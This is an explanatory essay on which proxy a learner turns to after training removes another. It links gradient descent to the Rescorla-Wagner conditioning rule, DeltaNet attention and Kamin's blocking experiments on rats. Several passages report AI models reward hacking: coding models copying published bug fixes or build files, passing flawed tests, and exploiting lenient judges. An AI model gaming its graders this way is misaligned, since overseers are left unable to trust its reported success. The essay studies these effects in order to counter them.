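# When training removes one proxy, which proxy does the learner use next?

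## Proxies and the ways of removing them

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a language model for long answers during training. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41.

Length was a proxy here, something that tends to earn a good score in training but isn't what the trainers want. Researchers have described similar shifts in image classifiers and coding agents, and psychologists have long studied a related effect, cue competition, in animals learning which cues predict food or shock. The question is how well anyone can predict, before removing a proxy, which one the learner will use next.

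### Cues, proxies and intended features

A cue is any property of the input or situation that a learner can use to predict an outcome. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a feature. The intended feature is the one the trainers want the learner to rely on. A proxy, or shortcut, is a cue or a way of earning reward that works in training but is not what the trainers want learned.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the two classes, so nothing in the training pictures identified shape as the intended feature. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout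 but could only guess when the experimenters moved the shapes around, because it had learned to use location.

Whether a cue is a proxy depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The water is a proxy if the task is to classify birds by their anatomy, but it is the intended feature if the task is to classify habitats. That correlation exists in the world, so collecting more photographs will not remove it. Other correlations come from careless sampling, as when one photographer supplied all the waterbird pictures and signed them.

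### How a network acquires a cue

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its weights. Trainers give it an input, compare its output with the right answer and compute a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, a program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts the weight slightly in the helpful direction, and repeats this over many examples. In the simplest network the prediction is a weighted sum of the cues, and with a squared-error loss each step is:

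change in a cue's weight = learning rate × (right answer − prediction) × size of the cue

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the same for every cue in the picture. For example, a picture might show a waterbird on a lake, with the right answer coded as 1, both weights at zero and a learning rate of 0.1. If the lake cue has size 1 and the half-hidden webbed feet have size 0.3, one step adds 0.1 to the lake's weight and 0.03 to the feet's. The formula has no term for what the trainers intended. Deep networks stack many such sums with nonlinear steps in between, so gradient descent also changes which properties the early layers extract.

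Developers train most large models in stages. They first pretrain a model on a broad collection of data, then fine-tune it by continuing gradient descent on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. So when fine-tuning starts, the model can already extract some cues and has some habits.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it the right answer. The model produces an output, a grader returns a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences. In GRPO, a common version for language models, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the update depends on each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest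 earn 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If six in eight succeed, each success gets only about 0.5.

When training depends on a reward, it can reinforce an exploit only if the model happens to produce it and is then rewarded, a condition that ordinary supervised training lacks. For example, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language-model judges that sometimes accept a lone "{" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A model that never answers "{" can't learn the trick from such a judge. Exploits like this are called reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term only for attacks on the reward or the measurement itself. Specification gaming is the wider class, in which an agent meets an objective as written but not its purpose.

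### Why compare networks with animals

In a conditioning experiment, an animal receives a cue, such as a tone, followed by an outcome, such as food. After enough pairings, it learns to respond to the tone alone, for example by salivating. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that the amount learned on each trial is proportional to the difference between the outcome and what the animal expected from all the cues present combined.

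Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981 that this is the delta rule, the update displayed above, which Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960 (Qiao 2025, *Attention as Conditioning*). *Keeping it simple* (2020) calls the psychologists' version an accidental rediscovery of a rule that engineers use to cancel noise on telephone lines. So the tone corresponds to the lake, the food to the label or the reward, and the salivation to the network's prediction. In both cases, learning depends on the shared error.

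The match is exact only for a one-layer linear network with squared error. A deep network builds its cues as it learns, while Rescorla and Wagner took theirs as given. Qiao's own mapping covers the associations that certain attention layers form while reading a prompt, not the slow training of weights. The theory doesn't fit animals perfectly either. *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, a review that ranks it as the most influential theory of associative learning to come out of animal research in 25 years, covers its failures as well as its successes. One failure matters for removing proxies. If the tone keeps coming without food, the response fades, but it can return after a delay or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned, whereas a single weight that training had driven to zero would stay at zero.

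### Four operations that share the name "removal"

Trainers who report removing a proxy may have done any of four things, and the learner ends up in a different position after each.

Trainers may have deleted the cue from the data, for instance by cropping out the lakes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) proposes this for robots that follow language instructions, removing the visual details that happen to accompany each task. A network that never sees a lake in training cannot learn to rely on lakes. But if trainers delete the lakes after the network has learned to use them, the cue's size is zero in every new example, so by the formula above its weight stops changing, and the network still relies on lakes when they reappear.

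Removing a proxy incompletely can be worse than not removing it at all. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained classifiers on photographs of objects overlaid with textures, then tested them on pictures whose texture indicated the wrong class. When the texture had always matched the class in training, the classifiers named the object correctly 11.4% of the time. Degrading the training images while keeping the texture equally predictive lowered that to 5.6%.

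Leaving the textures fully visible but breaking their correlation with the label did help. With textures that matched the class only at chance level, accuracy on the conflicting pictures was 56.9%. In the bird example, this means showing waterbirds on land as often as on water. A network that already relies on the background then makes errors, and training on those errors reduces its reliance on the background. The benefit lasts only while the data stay balanced. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks this way and then fine-tuned them on pictures where texture predicted the class again. After one pass through those pictures, the networks followed the texture on 82.7% of conflicting pictures, up from 6.8%.

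A penalty, by contrast, leaves the cue in the data, where it still predicts the outcome. The trainers add a term to the loss, or subtract one from the reward, when the model uses the cue. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, subtracted four or eight points from the reward for every hundred tokens. General-purpose penalties on a network's weights can backfire. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) tests several on synthetic data, where the correct weights are known. In one case, a single shortcut carried about the same information as two concepts missing from the researchers' list of known concepts. An L1 penalty, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights, put all the weight on the shortcut.

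The remaining operation, closing a loophole so that using it no longer brings reward, is used in reinforcement learning. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports coding models that looked up the published fix for a bug in the project's version history, or copied a finished implementation out of a build folder. The developers removed the history, the build files and the spare copies of the code. Developers can also close a loophole by repairing the grader, so that the model can still try the trick but gets no reward for it. Under GRPO, this makes the trick rarer only if another answer in the group succeeds. If all eight answers fail, they all get the average reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

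### Unmasking, growth and discovery

Substitution is a rise in the influence of one proxy after trainers remove or penalise another. It can come about in three ways.

In unmasking, the learner was already using the next proxy, and removing the first one only made the next one's effect visible. Alavi (2026) works this out in *Peel, Don't Whack* for a linear model in which each cue adds its weight to the score when it agrees with the label and subtracts it when it disagrees. Suppose the bird's anatomy has weight 1, the background 2, and the photographer's signature 1.5. An unsigned picture of a waterbird on a lake scores 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the network gets it right. Now the trainers randomise the backgrounds and retrain. In Alavi's model the background's weight drops to zero and the other weights keep their relative sizes, so the same picture scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the network gets it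 wrong. The network relies on signatures exactly as much as before, but it now makes mistakes on unsigned waterbirds because the lake no longer gives the right answer what Alavi calls "accidental support".

The remaining proxies grow only if training continues. Removing a proxy brings back the error it used to cancel, and under the squared-error update the remaining cues gain weight to cancel that error instead. (This does not happen in the logistic version of Alavi's model, because each cue's weight depends only on its own reliability.) For example, in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model against a flawed set of tests with three known exploits, until about 40% of its outputs passed those tests while failing the complete ones. They then copied the model, blocked two of the exploits in each copy and continued training.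 Sixty steps later, the one open exploit accounted for between 49% and 61% of outputs, depending on which exploit it was. That is more than all three together had accounted for before the copying, so the further training had strengthened it.

Discovery means that the learner starts using a proxy it had never used before. Evidence for this is thinner, since it is hard to show that a behaviour was wholly absent earlier. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports using a dedicated "hack agent" to probe coding environments after they had been cleaned up. The agent found many exploits that had never been seen in training and that the cleanup did not cover. Many unused proxies were therefore still available, though an agent told to look for them may find some that an ordinary learner would miss.

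The next cue may also be the intended feature. In the bird example, an anatomy weight of 2 would have given the unsigned waterbird a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 once the background was gone, and the network would have classified it correctly. Trainers need not always remove every proxy, because the network uses the intended feature once it outweighs the proxies that remain. Similarly, when Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of their model to the complete tests, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and honest solutions recovered. But the model had not lost the ability to hack. When the flawed tests returned 80 steps later, its hacking rate rose back above 25% in 22 steps, whereas the original model had needed 164.

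Sometimes a learner that loses one cue has no other to use. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were actually smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer do the task.

### Telling the three apart

Tests can show which cue a learner relies on by making cues that went together in training conflict. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, if task A always came with visual detail A in training, the test pairs the instruction for task A with detail B. The paper counts how often the robot attempts task B separately from how often it succeeds at task A, because a robot can also fail through clumsiness. Park and colleagues also use pictures that suppress one cue at a time. For reward hacks, researchers can measure the share of outputs that use each exploit.

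The experimenter needs three such measurements for each candidate proxy and for the intended feature. The second requires neutralising the old proxy, or regrading existing outputs without it, before any further training.

| | Reliance before removal | Just after, with no further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasking | Present | Unchanged, but now visible in the errors | Roughly unchanged |
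| Growth | Present, perhaps weak | Unchanged | Higher |
| Discovery | None found | None found | Present |

For a learned reward, the last column has to come from answers the model writes after retraining. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias has gone or moved elsewhere.

A larger drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a network relies more on a proxy. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, trained networks to classify cars in pictures where both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually matched the type of car. Under standard training, accuracy dropped by 11.3 points when only the object was of the wrong kind. With a method that corrected for the background, it dropped by 26.9 points. The network may have come to rely more on the object, or it may have relied on the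 object as much as before but made less use of the background, which still matched the car. Testing this would require changing only the object in each picture and measuring how much the network's score changes under both kinds of training.

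## The Rescorla-Wagner rule and its forecast

When a learner loses a cue, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives a number for how far each remaining cue should grow. Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, described each cue by its associative strength V, which stands for how strongly the cue makes the learner expect the outcome. On each trial, the strength of every cue present changes as follows:

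change in V of cue i = α_i × β × (λ − total V of the cues present)

Here λ is the outcome that occurred, for example 1 for food and 0 for no food. The bracket is the prediction error, α_i is the salience of cue i, and β is a learning rate. Both α_i and β lie between 0 and 1.

Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call the total inside the bracket by far the rule's most important feature. Earlier theories compared the outcome with the strength of each cue by itself, so they predicted that a cue would gain as much strength when trained with other cues as when trained alone.

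In the one-layer network of the bird example, a cue's salience is proportional to the square of its size, because the size scales both the weight update and the cue's contribution to the prediction. The lake has size 1 and the webbed feet have size 0.3, so their saliences are in the ratio 1 to 0.09.

### Three cues trained together

Suppose three cues, A, B and C, have saliences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The outcome is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. In the bird pictures, A could be the lake, B the photographer's signature and C the webbed feet, which are the intended feature. All three cues appear in every picture of a waterbird and start with a strength of zero.

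On the first trial the error is 1, so A gains 0.20, B gains 0.10 and C gains 0.05. The learner now expects 0.35. On the second trial the error is 0.65, and the gains are 0.13, 0.065 and about 0.03. The error shrinks by 35% per trial. After 11 trials it is below 0.01 and learning has practically stopped, with A at 0.57, B at 0.29 and C at 0.14. Each cue's share is its salience divided by the total salience, so A gets 0.4/0.7.

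B would have reached 1 if trained alone, but trained with A and C it reaches only 0.29, because they removed most of the error before B could gain more strength. This effect is called overshadowing. Under the older theories, all three cues would have reached 1, so the learner would have had nothing more to learn about B and C after A was deleted.

Now the trainers delete A. On the first picture without it, B and C still have strengths of 0.29 and 0.14, so the learner predicts 0.43 instead of 1. In the terms used above, this is unmasking, because B's influence is easier to see but its strength hasn't changed. If training continues, B and C divide the prediction error of 0.57 two to one, in proportion to their saliences, and end at 0.67 and 0.33. This growth is slow. The error takes 25 trials to fall below 0.01, because B and C have less total salience than the three cues had together.

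So the rule predicts that the learner will use the signature next, because it is the most salient cue remaining. The feet also gain associative strength, but they remain a weaker cue than the signature.

### When A came first

The order of training can make B and C much weaker at deletion. Suppose the learner first sees A alone with the outcome until A's strength reaches 1, and then sees all three together. A already predicts the whole outcome, so the error is zero and B and C gain no strength. This effect is called blocking, and Leon Kamin showed in 1969 that rats learned very little about a new cue for shock if an old cue already signalled it.

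Deleting A from the blocked learner makes its expectation fall from 1 to 0, rather than to 0.43 as before. With further training, B and C still reach the same values, 0.67 and 0.33. Every trial adds twice as much to B as to C, whatever the size of the error, so if both start at zero and always appear together, their values stay in a two-to-one ratio. Partial blocking gives the same end point. The history of A affects how far the expectation drops and how much B and C then grow, but does not change their order.

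Blocking, however, makes growth hard to distinguish from discovery. An experimenter who measured the blocked learner would find no reliance on B before the deletion or just after it, and strong reliance later. A newly found proxy would produce the same pattern, even though B had been in every picture from the start. Blocked cues and new cues follow the same rule. If a new cue D with salience 0.3 first appeared at the deletion, D would end at 0.50, B at 0.33 and C at 0.17, so D would be the next proxy.

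B is sure to end up stronger than C only if the learner has had the same prior training on both. Suppose C was trained separately first and starts at 0.6 when all three cues are presented together. Training then settles at 0.23 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.66 for C. After A is removed, B reaches 0.27 and C reaches 0.73, so C stays ahead even though it has half B's salience. Pretrained models start fine-tuning with histories of this kind, so anyone applying the rule to them needs to know the cues' starting strengths as well as their saliences.

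### Penalising A instead of deleting it

One way to add a penalty to the rule is to mix two kinds of trial. In some, A appears alone and the outcome is −0.5. In the others, all three cues appear and the outcome is still 1. The errors are zero only when A has a strength of −0.5 and the three strengths sum to 1, so the strengths of B and C must sum to 1.5. Dividing that sum two to one gives B a strength of 1.0 and C a strength of 0.5.

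Psychologists call this superconditioning. A cue with negative strength makes the learner expect less than it gets, so the cues presented with it grow past their usual limit to make up the difference. Experimenters can't give an animal a negative amount of food, so they produce the negative strength through a procedure that Pearce and Bouton describe. They pair one cue with the outcome, then present it together with a second cue and withhold the outcome. The total expectation is too high on those trials, so the second cue's strength falls below zero.

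In general, the strengths of the remaining cues must sum to the compound's outcome minus A's strength on those trials. The rows below compare different ways of discouraging A on this basis. Each row starts from the learner trained on the three cues together.

| What the trainers do | Final V of A | Final V of B | Final V of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | 0.57, but absent | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A alone brings 0, all three still bring 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
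| A alone brings −0.5, all three still bring 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A alone brings −0.5, all three bring only 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All three bring only 0.5, A never appears alone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

A penalty should therefore strengthen the next proxy more than deletion does, but only if examples containing A and the other cues keep their full reward. If the trainers subtract the same 0.5 wherever A appears, those compound examples lose reward too, and B gains no more than it would from deletion. If A never appears without the other cues, the learner can't attribute the lower reward to A alone, and B weakens along with A.

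The difference matters for penalties like the one that Lamparth and colleagues put on length, which applied whether or not an answer had other merits. On this reading the rule gives no reason to expect superconditioning from them, though some substitution would still follow. (The reading is loose. A length penalty acts on what a model writes, whereas the rule is about what a learner expects when it meets a cue.)

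### Salient cues lead, reliable cues overtake

So far the cues have been equally reliable. In the next example they differ. It starts with the blocked learner after A is deleted, with B and C at zero. Half the pictures show waterbirds, for which the outcome is 1, and half show landbirds, for which it is 0. The webbed feet, C, appear in every waterbird picture and no landbird picture. The signature, B, appears in 80% of the waterbird pictures and 20% of the landbird pictures. The saliences and learning rate are the same as before.

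On the first trial, averaging over all the pictures that might come up, B gains 0.04 and C gains 0.025. B's higher salience more than makes up for the pictures in which it is missing. Averaged over random orders of pictures, the two strengths then develop like this:

| Trials | B: more salient, right 80% of the time | C: less salient, always right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
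| 43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

B leads for about 40 trials and then declines because of its mistakes. A signed landbird produces a negative error that weakens B but doesn't affect C, which is absent from the image. An unsigned waterbird produces a positive error that strengthens only C. While the total expectation is low, these corrections are small compared with the gains that B and C share, so salience determines which is stronger. Later the shared gains fade, and most of the remaining change comes from the corrections.

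Which proxy the learner uses next can therefore depend on when the trainers look. After 20 trials, they find that it has moved on to the signature, and after 200, that it has mostly moved on to the feet. If every remaining proxy makes mistakes and the intended feature makes none, the rule predicts that with enough further training the learner will rely most on the intended feature. If a proxy is as reliable as the intended feature in the training data, no amount of training will do this, and which one the learner relies on more depends on salience and history.

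A related prediction concerns relative validity, which is how well a cue predicts the outcome compared with the other cues present. Suppose a light comes on in every trial, together with either a high or a low tone, and food follows half the trials. In the first version, food always follows the high tone and never the low one. In the second, food follows each tone half the time. The light is followed by food equally often in both versions, but the learner should rely on it less in the first, where the tones predict food better than the light does.

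With equal saliences and a single learning rate, the rule predicts that the light ends with an associative strength of 0.33 in both versions. Its rank changes because the high tone reaches 0.67 in the first version, above the light, while each tone reaches only 0.17 in the second, below it. The rule predicts a weaker association for the light in the first version than in the second only if the learning rate is higher on trials with food than on trials without. Doubling the rate on food trials leaves the light at 0.33 in the first version and raises it to 0.44 in the second. This is why the simulator for models of conditioning in *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026) accepts two separate rates.

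### Absent cues stay as they are

The rule updates only the cues present on a trial, so A keeps its strength of 0.57 after the deletion, however long the learner trains on B and C.

If A comes back, the learner expects 0.57 + 0.67 + 0.33 = 1.57, more than any picture delivers. The surplus is a negative error, which lowers the strength of each cue in proportion to its salience. They settle at 0.24 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.25 for C. A is still the most salient cue but is now the weakest, because B and C gained strength while A was absent. Under the rule, temporarily removing a cue can therefore change the ranking permanently.

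The same restriction prevents the rule from revising the strength of an absent cue. Suppose that after training on all three cues, the learner sees A alone with the full outcome until A reaches 1. The rule leaves B and C at 0.29 and 0.14, whereas a person might reason that A had been responsible for the outcome all along and that B and C deserve less credit. Animals and people do sometimes revise absent cues, an effect called retrospective revaluation, which the original rule can't produce.

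### What the forecast takes for granted

The arithmetic above assumes that the cues' predictions are summed. Dayan and Long note that several sophisticated conditioning experiments challenge this assumption and favour models in which cues compete over the prediction. This matters for predicting the next proxy because, if a learner averaged its cues' predictions and A, B and C each predicted 1, deleting A would leave the average at 1. There would then be no error to make the predictions of B and C grow.

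The other assumption is that salience stays fixed. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend more to a cue that predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and less to a cue that does not. On his account, blocking occurs because the animal stops attending to the redundant cue, not because no prediction error remains. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed almost the reverse in 1980, that animals attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. Each proposal has experimental support, and Pearce and Bouton conclude that blocking probably has more than one cause.

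The two accounts make different predictions about what happens after A is removed. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the learner picks up a blocked B as fast as a new cue of the same salience. Under Mackintosh's, the learner has come to ignore B, so learning about B should start slowly and a new cue could overtake it. Evidence on which is right would help to decide whether training a model for a long time on one proxy makes rival proxies easier or harder to pick up later. The numbers here assume that salience stays fixed.

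### The same rule in networks

In *Conditioning and categorization*, Gluck and Bower show that the Rescorla-Wagner rule and the delta rule are the same equation, provided that cues are coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and that trials with and without the outcome share one learning rate. A network trained with the delta rule under these conditions therefore behaves like the single-rate learner in the example of the light and the tones.

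Gluck and Bower also note the standard result that the delta rule finds weights that predict every outcome correctly if such weights exist, and otherwise approaches the weights with the smallest squared error. The weight on the reliable feet overtakes the weight on the signature because the only weights that fit every bird picture in that example are 1 for the feet and 0 for the signature.

It also shows where least squares has nothing to contribute. When A, B and C always appear together, any three strengths that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Strengths of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 do, and so do 0, 0 and 1. Minimising the error doesn't favour either. Saliences and starting strengths choose among the solutions, and they choose again when a cue disappears. (A logistic loss, the usual choice for image classifiers, divides the work among cues differently.)

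The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event, so it makes no predictions about the interval between cue and outcome, though that interval strongly affects how well animals learn. *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) replaces the single update per trial with updates from moment to moment. When an agent takes many steps before it earns a reward, a proxy that appears early and one that appears late may therefore compete differently from two cues in one photograph.

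### Conditioning inside a prompt

Some language models also use the delta rule, but to update a short-term memory as they read a prompt. The usual mechanism for such memory is softmax attention. For each token, the model computes and stores a key, which works like an address, and a value, which is the content at that address. To look something up, it compares a query with every stored key and returns an average of the values, giving the most weight to values whose keys match best.

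Linear attention saves memory by keeping one table of fixed size, a matrix that turns keys into values. Its simplest version adds each new pair to the table without checking what is already there, so old and new entries can collide. DeltaNet, a later version, first looks up what the table would return for the new key, compares that with the new value, and corrects the difference. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) gives the update as

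new table = old table − β × (old table × key − value) × keyᵀ

where the old table times the key is the prediction, the value is the target and β is a learning rate. (The superscript turns the key on its side, so that the product is again a table.) Replace the key with the cues present, the value with the outcome and the table with the associative strengths, and this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule for an outcome made of several numbers. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) describes the same step as erasing the old value stored under a key and writing a new one.

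This is used in practice. Alibaba's language model Qwen3-Next has 48 layers, in which runs of Gated DeltaNet blocks alternate with attention blocks, according to its model card as reported in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026). The gate is an extra factor that shrinks every entry in the table slightly with each token.

The table is separate from the model's trained weights. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, call the table's entries fast weights because they change with every token and serve as short-term memory. The parameters that compute keys, values and learning rates change only during training. A developer who removes a proxy from the training data is trying to change those parameters. What follows is about the fast weights, so it can't show which proxy will emerge from fine-tuning.

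Qiao runs the classic animal-conditioning experiments on the DeltaNet update. To test blocking, Qiao first gives the memory p pairings of cue A with an outcome, then pairings of A and B together with the same outcome. A control memory gets an irrelevant cue instead of A in the first phase. The blocking index is 1 minus the ratio of the blocked memory's response to B to the control's response to B. It is 0 if the earlier training on A made no difference and 1 if the blocked memory learned nothing about B.

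For non-overlapping cues, Qiao proves that the index is exactly 1 − (1 − a)^p, where a is the learning rate for a single cue. In the earlier example, each pairing of A with the outcome removes a fraction a of the remaining error. After p pairings, (1 − a)^p of the error is left when B arrives, so B gains that fraction of the associative strength it would have gained from scratch. With a = 0.3 and eight pairings, the index is 0.942. The number of later pairings with B does not change the index. Linear attention without the correction gives an index of exactly 0, since it stores B's pairing with the outcome regardless of what A predicts.

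This result no longer holds when the gate keeps only 90% of the table's contents at each step. Blocking is then 0.712 after one pairing of the two cues and 0.156 after sixteen. A's strength fades as the pairings go on, so the error grows again and B gains strength. A blocked cue can therefore grow stronger even when the cue that blocked it has not been removed.

These are properties of the formula, and a trained model could in principle learn keys and learning rates that cancel them. Qiao therefore trained small models with one or two attention layers to memorise lists of 4 to 16 random cue-outcome pairs, then tested them on conditioning experiments that were not in their training data. To check whether B was blocked, he presented it together with G, a cue the model had learned to associate with a different outcome. If B carries little weight, the output should match G's outcome.

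By this test, the blocking index in one-layer models was 0.259 for DeltaNet, 0.020 for plain linear attention and 0.006 for softmax attention. Two-layer models showed a similar contrast. Blocking was also stronger when A had four initial pairings rather than one, as the formula predicts. So competition between cues survives training, but it is far weaker than predicted. On a direct measure of how closely the response to B points towards the outcome, the DeltaNet index was 0.084, whereas the formula with the learned rates gives about 0.96.

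Qiao traced most of that loss to the way the models represent two cues at once. In the proof, the key for A and B together is the sum of their separate keys, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule assumes. In the trained models, every key is rescaled to the same length, and the combined key is only partly a sum. This difference alone roughly halves blocking inside the attention layer, and the processing between that layer and the final output shrinks it further. Making the cues resemble each other weakened blocking but did not eliminate it. Even in this favourable case, where the network contains the rule term for term, the rule predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size.

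Another experiment, Qiao's backward blocking, distinguishes the delta rule from a learner that re-evaluates earlier trials. It first pairs A and B together with an outcome of 1 eight times, which leaves each cue with a value of 0.5. It then pairs A alone with the same outcome eight times. Under the delta rule, B stays at 0.5 because it is absent from these later trials. If the two cues overlap, B rises, because some of what the memory learns about A also applies to B. Exact least squares, which a layer called MesaNet recomputes at every step from all the data it has seen, lowers B from 0.5 to 0.0001. Since the outcome is 1 both for A alone and for A and B together, only a value of zero for B fits all the trials.

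Reversing the experiment tests substitution. Suppose the second phase presents A alone, without the outcome. Under the delta rule, A falls to zero and B stays at 0.5 until the learner meets B again. Under exact least squares, B rises almost to 1 before then, because the fit must still account for the earlier successes and A can no longer explain them. The weight on the next proxy would then grow during training on examples that don't contain it. Both methods minimise the same squared error, so knowing a learner's objective isn't enough to forecast what it will do with an absent cue.

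Qiao also tested whether an extinguished response can return. By the formula, presenting a cue with an outcome of zero removes the association from the DeltaNet table, and later entries under unrelated keys can't restore it, but softmax attention keeps the original tokens. The test for renewal paired a cue with an outcome in one context, marked by an extra token, then presented the cue with a zero outcome in a second context, and finally presented it again in the first. In softmax models, the response to the cue recovered by 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two, excluding any contribution from the context token alone. The return of the first context token makes the query resemble the original pairings again, so they regain their weight in the average.

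Of 21 models with error-correcting memories, 18 showed no such recovery. This is weak support for erasure, because there was little extinction to undo. In a separate test, eight zero-outcome trials removed only 13.9% of the response in one-layer DeltaNet models, and unrelated filler pairs in their place removed 9.3%. The three models that did recover were among those with the most extinction. The softmax result is more convincing, since the softmax models lost 94.2% of the response in the same test.

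Hybrids such as Qwen3-Next contain both kinds of memory, but Qiao did not test any full-scale model. If a user corrects a hybrid halfway through a long conversation, the DeltaNet layers may overwrite the old association while the attention layers keep it available for contexts that resemble the start of the conversation. Whether the old cue or its replacement then controls the answer would depend on how later layers combine the two kinds of memory, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule has no term for that.

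## What animals and people do when the winning cue is removed

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that removing a strong cue will not by itself strengthen the weaker cue trained with it, and that the weaker cue will grow stronger only if it keeps appearing with the outcome. Psychologists have tested this on rats since the 1960s. Nearly all their experiments use two cues, a winner and a loser, so they are better evidence on whether and when a loser takes over than on which of several losers takes over first.

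### Kamin's blocking experiments

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), Leon Kamin trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. Four times a day, a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. As the rats learned to fear the cue, they stopped pressing while it lasted. Kamin measured this by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total presses during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

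After training, Kamin presented the light alone without a shock. The median ratios below come from that paper and a companion report, Kamin's *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*. Each group had 8 to 20 rats.

| Training with shock | Ratio when tested with the light |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of noise and light together | 0.05 |
| 16 of noise, then 8 of both | 0.45 |
| 24 of noise, none with the light | 0.44 |
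| 4 of noise, then 8 of both | 0.26 |
| 8 of both, then 16 of noise | 0.25 |
| 16 of noise, then 8 of both with a shock four times as strong | 0.14 |

The second row shows blocking. These rats had the same eight trials with the light as those in the first row, yet they feared it no more than rats that had never been shocked with the light on. When Kamin gave 24 trials of both cues instead of eight, the ratio was again 0.45. The rule predicts this. Four noise trials left some error, so blocking was partial. Making the shock stronger restored the error, and the rats learned about the light. Another group received the strong shock from the beginning and was still blocked, with a ratio of 0.36, so the change in the shock mattered more than its strength.

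The light evidently disturbed blocked rats, although Kamin first suspected that they didn't notice it. When it joined the familiar noise for the first time, the median ratio of 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15 before any shock arrived. The rats also learned a little about the light. Kamin gave blocked rats four trials of the light with shock and compared them with rats for which the light was new. The blocked rats learned slightly faster, with a median ratio of 0.28 over the four trials against 0.38 for the others. A third group, which had met the light and noise together only once, also scored 0.28. The blocked rats had therefore gained nothing measurable from the seven trials with both cues that followed the first.

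Overshadowing occurs even when neither cue is trained first. Kamin paired the light with a quiet noise of 50 decibels from the first trial. After eight trials the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise, although rats readily learn to fear the same noise when it comes alone. He then directly tested what happens when the winning cue is removed, by dropping the light and continuing to train with the noise. The rats started with almost no fear of the noise and learned about it no faster than untrained rats.

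With a shock four times as strong, rats trained on the light and the quiet noise almost completely stopped pressing during either cue. Kamin reasoned that overshadowing is a fast form of blocking, in which the light becomes a reliable signal before the noise has gained much strength. On his account, a strong shock makes both cues gain strength so quickly that neither gets far enough ahead to block the other. Another possible explanation comes from the Rescorla-Wagner rule, under which a stronger shock gives the cues more associative strength to share. Even the noise's small share may then be enough to stop a rat from pressing. If so, the noise was still the weaker cue, but the rats pressed too little during either cue to reveal the difference.

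### Extinguishing the winner

Psychologists have more often extinguished the winning cue than removed it from the training trials. They present it alone, without the outcome, until the response fades, and then test the losing cue. The losing cue never appears during extinction, so under the original rule its strength can't change.

Kamin ran this test too. One group of rats had four trials of noise with shock, eight of noise and light with shock, and then 12 of noise without shock. The rats showed no fear of the light. Without the extinction trials, the suppression ratio would have been about 0.26, indicating some fear, so extinguishing the noise hadn't strengthened the response to the light. If anything the response had weakened, perhaps because the test came some days later. But when Kamin extinguished the noise before introducing the light, the noise no longer blocked learning about the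 light. Blocking therefore depended on how strongly the noise predicted the shock while the rats were learning about the light.

In 1981 Kaufman and Bolles reported that rats responded more to an overshadowed cue after the overshadowing cue was extinguished. Matzel, Schachtman and Miller found a similar, moderate recovery in 1985, but only when they extinguished the overshadowing cue itself. Extinguishing a different cue for shock made no difference.

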